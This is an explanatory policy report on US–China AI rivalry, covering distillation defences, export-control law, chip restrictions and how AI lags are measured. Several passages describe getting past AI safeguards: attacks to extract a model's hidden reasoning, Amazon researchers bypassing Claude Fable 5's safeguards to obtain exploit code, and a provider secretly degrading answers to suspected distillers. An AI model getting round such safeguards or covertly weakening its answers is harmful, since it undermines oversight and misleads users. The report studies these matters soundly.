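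The companies rely more on technical safeguards. They look for coordinated patterns of questions, share warnings with one another and hide their models' detailed reasoning. OpenAI closes thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts in some weeks, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) by 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet. The article also describes an experiment from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in which copies of one student model trained on a teacher model's exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than copies trained on only summaries and final answers.

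Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful to a rival, as long as the reasoning stays hidden. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract it succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI designed both the defence and the attacks, and outsiders may think of attacks it did not test. In September the company had reported a real campaign to extract hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but it offered no hard evidence for the link (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

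Defences against distillation also affect honest customers. The three security agencies advised companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic had already tried this with Claude Fable 5 and apologised in June, after researchers complained that secretly worse answers could spoil their tests. Anthropic now sends suspected requests to a weaker model, and the user can see that this has happened. This is fairer, but it also makes it easier for a distiller to find out what triggers the safeguard. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning because businesses that let AI agents work unattended read the reasoning for early signs that an agent has gone wrong.

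Members of Congress have proposed several laws. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write voluntary standards for defending models. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes ordinary research. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports a separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and calls for the government to put offending laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. By mid-October the government had listed no company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

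A ban on distillation would be almost impossible to enforce, because any legitimate customer can save answers and train on them later. It would also hurt smaller American developers who depend on the technique. Fedasiuk would instead punish companies that commit large-scale fraud by using false identities and evading access rules. This seems more workable, although investigators would still have to trace the accounts to a particular laboratory.

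Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, fears that China is deliberately following the United States. He says Chinese companies can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending, then leap ahead when American investment falters. The first part is plausible, but leaping ahead would be harder, because a company that had mostly distilled other companies' models would have to start doing the research it had relied on them to do.

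### The delay of GLM-5.5

The first public sign that safeguards against distillation are slowing a Chinese laboratory came on 26 November 2026. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month but had not done so, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards.

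Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, a delay of about a month. The same person said that new American limits on computing power could push the release into 2027, and Moonshot expects longer intervals between its models if it loses its computers abroad. Any further delay to GLM-5.5 would therefore be weak evidence of the effect of the safeguards alone.

The evidence comes from one anonymous source, and large training runs often finish late for other reasons. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. If that is true, the company has partly worked around the problem within weeks.

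### Selling answers without teaching rivals

A company cannot hide everything that another model could learn from. OpenAI can conceal how its model planned a computer program, but it has to hand over the program because the customer paid for it. Agents reveal more than chatbots. When an agent repairs software on a customer's machine, the customer can record which files it opened, which commands it ran and how it recovered from mistakes. A rival can use such a record to teach its own model how to do the whole job.

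A rival can start collecting a model's answers the day it goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Suppose a laboratory starts selling a model three months after finishing it, and a rival needs four more months to collect answers and train on them. The lag by this route would be seven months. Delaying the sale by another three months would extend the lag to ten, but businesses in the laboratory's own country would also get the model three months later.

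Selling only to trusted customers is a compromise that fails if one of them resells access or a false account gets approved. If someone then trains a model on the answers and releases its weights, other developers can use that model to train their own. They can run it on their own computers, where no American company can see their questions or cut off their access.

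## What can governments lawfully keep secret or forbid to export?

While a company can close the account of a rival it suspects of copying its model, a government can make sharing the model a crime, but only if a law covers the model. Most American laws of this kind grew out of the Cold War, and they suit blueprints, machines and uranium better than a service anyone can use through a web browser.

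### Secrecy orders and nuclear secrets

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the American patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if defence agencies conclude that publication would harm national security. An order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. About 6,000 orders are in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device and risked prison if he discussed it. The government withdrew the order within about two months, after his university protested.

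Secrecy orders hardly affect AI. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, point out that the orders apply only to patent applications, whereas AI researchers usually post new results online almost immediately. Laboratories that have since become more secretive can also avoid the orders, because they don't have to patent their training methods. The patent office is newly willing to accept such patents, so government reviewers may see a few more methods.

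Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design a nuclear weapon or make its fuel is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much of the same information. No higher court ever decided whether the Constitution allows the government to classify a private person's ideas.

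Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Fischer and colleagues thought this very unlikely in 2021, partly because the government had no obvious motive and partly because many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional. The first reason has weakened. In June 2026 the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The constitutional doubt remains, and such a law would also be less practical than in 1946, when nearly everyone who knew how to build a nuclear bomb worked for a government. It would turn the daily work of many thousands of private machine learning engineers into state secrets, and their employers would have trouble selling anything based on it.

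A gentler option is for the government to read papers before publication and ask researchers to leave out dangerous details, as it once did in cryptography. Fischer and colleagues expected few AI researchers to submit papers voluntarily, because they compete to publish first. The leading companies now withhold most of their methods for commercial reasons.

### Export licences and what they leave out

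The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. Its rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing a controlled design to Germany counts as an export, just as shipping a machine there does.

Under the US deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. A chip company may therefore need a licence to show certain designs to an engineer on a temporary work visa, but not to a colleague with a green card.

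These rules have two large exceptions. The first is information that its owner has published without restricting who may pass it on, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. The second is fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and for which they have accepted no secrecy conditions. A Chinese student in Boston can therefore help a university laboratory invent a new training method, as long as everyone is free to publish it. According to Lawfare, a company's proprietary information generally qualifies for neither exception.

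US export rules do not cover published papers, open-source code or open weights. They do cover a laboratory's unpublished training methods, but sharing these requires a licence only if the government has put the technology on its control list or restricted the particular recipient. The list has no entry for general methods of training language models, so an AI company in San Francisco can generally explain its best methods to a foreign engineer on its staff without a licence.

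*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) gives some of the reasons for leaving such methods off the export control list. It compares general-purpose AI software to a machine shop in which engineers make specialised tools. American companies gave this software away because they wanted the whole world to use it, so they had no reason to help the government contain it. Flynn also feared that restricting what researchers could tell foreign colleagues would drive talent away. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, though many were citizens or permanent residents and would not have needed licences.

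Flynn thought controls could work better on trained systems, because each served a single narrow purpose and its owner already wanted to prevent copying. Owners of closed models still want to prevent copying, but one model can now both write advertisements and find flaws in a bank's software. A government can therefore no longer control the dangerous use by adding a separate product to a control list.

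### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mainly with chips but also added what the Federal Register describes as a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was more than 10²⁶ computational operations in training, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to reach it.

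The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because restricting them would achieve little if anyone could download an equally powerful model. The control would therefore have narrowed each time a developer in any country released a stronger open-weight model. The rule might have covered only a handful of models by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3.

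Nobody found out how well the control on model weights worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. Companies and allied governments had objected mainly to the rule's worldwide system of chip licences, and the control on weights was dropped largely as a result.

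The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal repeal of most of it, including the category for weights, to 19 November 2026. No dedicated rule now covers a company sending closed weights to a server abroad, but the government can still write to that company and require it to get a licence.

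### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and repairing software flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

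On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

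Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is but not the user's nationality, and Canadians or Indians may be using an American company's account. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed that Amazon had raised a real concern and that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

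Later tests support Anthropic's position on the particular flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. If so, a Chinese intelligence service did not need Fable to find them. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but other laboratories could repeat them. The government still had a broader reason to worry, because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. A bypass that worked on every kind of request would have given the public something close to Mythos, though no tester had found one.

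On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable remained unavailable. He could change the list at any time. The Commerce Department had in effect replaced a test of each user's nationality with a list of employers. A company can easily apply such a list because it knows which organisation holds each account, but the approach works only for a product with few customers.

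The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Sobhan reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

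The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had good reason to agree to such a request, because a competitor had just lost its best product for two weeks.

The order took effect within hours, far faster than any control on machines or people. But it also cut off the people Washington wanted to help. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and some European lawmakers began to speak of an American "kill switch". The day after the order, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.AI released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. Z.AI must have trained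 the model long before, so the shutdown did not cause the release, but it gave foreign customers a strong reason to consider GLM-5.2.

### Is an answer an export?

The Commerce Department based the order on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach a military intelligence service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second power concerns a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreign person, including Britons and Canadians.

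A more basic difficulty is that both powers depend on an export, and a customer who asks Fable a question receives only an answer. The weights stay on a server, probably in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website when the law firm Mayer Brown published *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and cloud companies had built their businesses around them. In 2016 the bureau added that a foreigner who could have reached some technology had not received it unless someone actually revealed it.

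The government's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers gives away part of the model, because rivals can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison is legally sound, although it makes distillation seem harder than it was for the Shanghai team. Even when distillation is easy, it does not give rivals the original weights.

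Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if a model explained how to make a missile part. Nobody disputes that an answer reaches the person who asked. But this theory would cover only certain answers, and Lutnick's letter named the models as a whole. A company would also have to judge each answer before sending it, because it could not know what a customer would ask.

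The Treasury has wider powers than Commerce and has used them to stop Americans from selling some cloud services to Russia. But those powers come from a sanctions law that protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. Anthropic could have tried a similar defence under the export rules, which do not cover published software, but that argument seems weaker because Anthropic had sold access to Fable and had never published the software.

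Anthropic obeyed the order and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that on 23 June the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. The department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to block.

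The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument by letting Commerce regulate remote use of controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Congress thinks Commerce lacks this power now. That is a reasonable inference, though legislators sometimes write a law because they are unsure whether a power already exists.

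Commerce avoided the question in November when it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Its new rule requires a licence for the chips themselves if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to such companies. The rule therefore applies to a physical shipment, which the department clearly has the power to control. The same approach would not work for Fable running on servers in Virginia, because only text leaves the country.

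Mayer Brown warns that the June interpretation, if correct, could cover any cloud product that includes AI and any foreign engineer who maintains one. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which the government was concerned only with these models' ability to attack computers. A published rule could set a technical threshold for that ability, and companies could then build nationality checks or separate services before releasing a model. The June order failed to separate foreigners from Americans partly because it allowed no time to prepare. Even with preparation, a determined foreign intelligence service could use a false identity, as Chinese distillers already do.

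### China's controls on its own technology

China's Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including software that uses personal data to recommend content. An American buyer could no longer get TikTok's recommendation algorithm without Beijing's consent. When investors including Oracle took control of the American business in January 2026, ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the new company.

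The Chinese government also puts pressure on people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The government has not published such limits as rules, so it is hard to tell how widely they apply.

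The Manus case shows that Beijing will try to keep an AI team even after its company has moved its headquarters abroad. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research. Its Chinese founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's Commerce Ministry announced a review in January 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

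Manus had relied partly on American models, so Beijing was probably protecting a talented team more than any single invention. It was also warning other founders that moving to Singapore would not free them from Chinese control. The order could return the company to its former owners, but Meta's engineers would keep whatever they had learned in the four months since the deal. The order may also encourage ambitious founders to leave China earlier, before they have anything for the government to review.

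While it restricted these people, the Chinese government let DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of some of their best models. It could forbid the next release. An American ban on publication would have to survive the free-speech objections that courts took seriously in the encryption cases, but Chinese companies have no comparable protection. Neither government can do much about earlier releases. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Two days after Washington's order took Fable offline, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Beijing banned exports of Qwen, the city could keep using its copy.

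## Do limits on computing power hold better than limits on knowledge?

A company that wants twice as much computing power has to buy or rent twice as many chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors, enough to fill a large building and use as much electricity as a small town. The knowledge of how to train such a model is easier to move, because an engineer who has it can take it abroad.

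### From chip design to lithography

Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, and they depend on one another across several countries.

| Step | What happens | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software | Nvidia, AMD; software from Synopsys and Cadence (United States) |
| Chipmaking machines | Factories buy machines that print, deposit and etch tiny patterns | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (United States) |
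| Processor | A factory turns discs of silicon into processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) |
| Memory | Other factories make stacks of very fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory into one unit | TSMC (Taiwan) |

No single company knows how to do every step of making advanced AI chips. Nvidia has no chip factory, TSMC cannot build the machines it uses, and ASML buys its most precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss. A spy at any one of them would learn only part of the process.

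The hardest machines to copy are the ones for lithography, which use light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. The smallest feature that such a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process and is about 0.3 in practice. The best deep-ultraviolet machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, get down to about 12.

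Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the licence since 2019.

Chinese factories get around this by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2025, according to The Diplomat's *Building the Pipeline* (2025), although a lack of machinery still held back more advanced production. (The "7 nanometres" is a name for a generation of chips and does not measure anything on them.)

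### The rules on buying chips

The October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can forbid TSMC to supply a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these controls. The 2022 rules also restricted know-how, and Americans now need a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. Within days of the 2022 rules, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

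Washington needs its allies' help to limit China's computing power, since a Chinese factory could otherwise buy Dutch or Japanese chipmaking machines. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how it has worked with both governments since 2022 to restrict such sales. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* says the United States rewarded countries that adopted matching rules by exempting them from some of its own.

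The government has both tightened and loosened its limits on chips. In January 2026 it reopened sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists conditions including a case-by-case review, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on volume. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

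A fixed limit on chip speed gets stricter as the best chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed at which Nvidia's data-centre chips process 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a 3.54-fold gap between the best chips and the permitted ones would grow to about 15-fold in three years if the government left the limit unchanged. A buyer can make up for slower chips by linking more of them, but has to pay for the extra chips and electricity.

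### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid much of the effect of American chip export controls by renting chips overseas. An American exporter could not ship 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips to Shanghai, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy them and let a Shanghai laboratory use them over the internet. Official opinions since 2009 had treated such rentals as outside the export rules. In May, Tan (2026) argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that a government trying to keep China from the most advanced AI would eventually have to restrict cloud access too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August, after the release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice, American officials were mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas.

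The interim final rule on licensing that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. It covers data centres that serve companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also applies if a data centre bought its chips to serve other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

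The threshold is low. A chip's score under the rule is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million equals about 760 H100s, well under half the number of similarly fast chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if their operator has linked them to share work, so a customer cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading the work across several sites.

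Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which the government thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes two exemptions. Companies with American headquarters can receive chips in the five countries if the shipments are reported monthly, and the rule does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The second exemption may be hard to police, because the same chips can train language models.

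The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, though the estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000. Even the lowest figure is many times the threshold for a foreign data centre. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, which ByteDance still partly owns, rather than a Chinese laboratory.

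Another weakness is that a company that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, as Manus did, might no longer count as Chinese under the rule. However, the Chinese government now has its own reasons to stop such moves.

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and owning them. That is true for a laboratory in the middle of a training run. The difference matters a good deal to a government, however, because it can order an American cloud company to cut off a customer but cannot switch off a smuggled chip in Shenzhen.

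### Signs that the limits slow Chinese laboratories

Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report in The Business Times.

Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve would add only about three months to its average lag, assuming that each new model matches what the leader could do four months earlier and that the leader keeps improving steadily. Moonshot's best model would be four to ten months behind with a release every six months, or seven on average, and four to sixteen months behind with a release every twelve, or ten on average. The lag would grow further if Moonshot also had to train weaker models, which seems likely for a company that has lost much of its computing power.

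The forecast comes from anonymous people and assumes a complete cut-off, while the rule allows licences and leaves American data centres open. But the forecast fits what Chinese developers have said in public. David Feith, a former American national security official, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called access to advanced chips a major constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and went back to Nvidia's.

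The November rule also seems to have affected the rental market. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Renting an Nvidia B300, one of the best Blackwell chips, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 a few weeks later. That 7 per cent fall is small, and other things may have contributed to it.

### Smuggling and Chinese-made chips

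Three and a half years after the first controls, restricted chips were still reaching China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, passing through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

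Those amounts are too small to supply a leading laboratory, but Kondi also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities paid, this would buy about 150,000 chips, or fewer once servers and cables are included. Kondi found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, but this does not prove that the chips went there, and the company could have kept some in South-East Asia and rented them out. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, told Fortune that smugglers would probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

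Better training methods also let Chinese laboratories do more with the chips they have, as DeepSeek did with V3. But laboratories need chips for failed experiments and for serving millions of customers, as well as for successful training runs, so efficiency eases the shortage but does not end it.

The longer-term threat to the controls is Chinese production. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C AI chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, and a B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the planned output equals roughly 190,000 B300s. A single campus, which Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold more than that. Huawei does not publish its output, so the plan is only a rough guide to how many chips it will make.

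Some of Huawei's chips also contain processors from Taiwan. Government officials told CSIS in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors, on orders from companies that hid Huawei's involvement. Fast memory is another constraint, because American rules have restricted its sale to China since December 2024 and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT is still learning to make it in large quantities.

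### What engineers took with them

Chipmaking is a good test of whether tacit knowledge travels with staff, because several senior people have moved to rival firms. Liang Mong-song, one of TSMC's leading researchers, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC. In a 2020 resignation letter, which he later withdrew, he wrote that he and some 2,000 engineers had done in three years what usually took others ten or more.

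SMIC advanced quickly under Liang. It began mass production of 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent, and was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, also about four years behind. The next generation took longer. Liang knew how to run a process, but SMIC did not have the ASML EUV machines that TSMC used. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with them in 2020, and SMIC did not sell anything close to those chips until 2025.

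Even a company that wants to move its own know-how needs time to do so. TSMC began building a factory in Arizona in 2021, sent American recruits to Taiwan for training and brought experienced technicians from Taiwan to Arizona. Large-scale production started at the end of 2024. Construction and permits took up some of that time, but TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for part of the delay.

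People have taken know-how from ASML too. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former employee to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia, which has no factory that could use it to make advanced chips. China is much better placed to use such technology. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Some of them worked under false names, and recruits received signing bonuses of up to $700,000. The machine filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The team was having trouble with the optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss.

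The Chinese government wanted the Shenzhen team's EUV machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. The Shenzhen team can go faster because it knows the method works and can take older ASML machines apart. If it succeeds in 2030, China will be about 11 years behind in commercial EUV chips. Former employees seem to have saved China years of work, but ten people who understand light sources cannot replace a supplier with decades of experience polishing mirrors.

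### Do controls make China self-sufficient?

In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort by worsening the shortages that drive it. Huang's commercial version of the argument is that if Nvidia cannot sell to a Chinese company, Huawei gets the sale, spends the money on research and gains programmers who know how to use its chips. American firms also lose income that would have paid for their own research. A 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, quoted in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, found that the controls impose "significant costs" on American producers of the technology.

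China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main export controls, and in 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. Beijing evidently wants its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips, so looser controls would not necessarily keep it dependent on them. The argument that controls spur China to build its own industry is also weaker for controls on chipmaking machines than for controls on chips. Losing access to Nvidia creates customers for Huawei, but SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, still needs lithography machines to serve them.

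Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* uses two scenarios to estimate how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, at home or remotely. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the US government enforces its limits on renting and smuggling chips and stops H200 sales to China.

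| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

If policy has no effect on Chinese production, the stricter rules leave the United States further ahead in either column. In the extreme version of the self-sufficiency argument, strict rules cause China to succeed, while under loose rules it struggles, and the United States ends up 5 times ahead in both cases. Even then, strict rules would give the United States a larger lead along the way, 12 times in 2027 instead of 7. These scenarios rest on assumptions about factories that China has yet to build, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.

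They also leave out retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines.

The comparison might change after 2030. China would have little to fear from later American controls if it could build its own EUV machines, but if it still rented American chips, it could lose access to them at short notice. Strict controls therefore make most sense for a government that expects the next few years to matter more than the decade after them.

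## How far ahead is the leading country, and how fast is a lead lost?

To measure a country's lead in AI, testers give both countries' models the same tests. They find when the leader first reached the score of the follower's best model, then count the time from that date to the release of the follower's model. Most recent estimates put China four to eight months behind the United States, but some are as short as six weeks. Testers can get very different answers from the same models, depending on which tests they use and how they match the scores.

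### From scores to months

Suppose the leader releases a model on 1 January that scores 50 on a programming test, and another on 1 May that scores 60. On 1 July the follower releases a model that scores 58. The lag is two months if it is counted from 1 May, when the leader first reached at least 58. It is six months if it is counted from 1 January, the release date of the only leading model the follower has beaten. Assuming the leader improved steadily between its two releases, it passed 58 in early April, and the lag is just under three months.

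The choice of test can also change the answer. If the same three models score 40, 70 and 40 on a hacking test, the follower has only matched the January model, and the lag is six months. If the follower has released nothing new by 1 September, all of these lags will have grown by two months.

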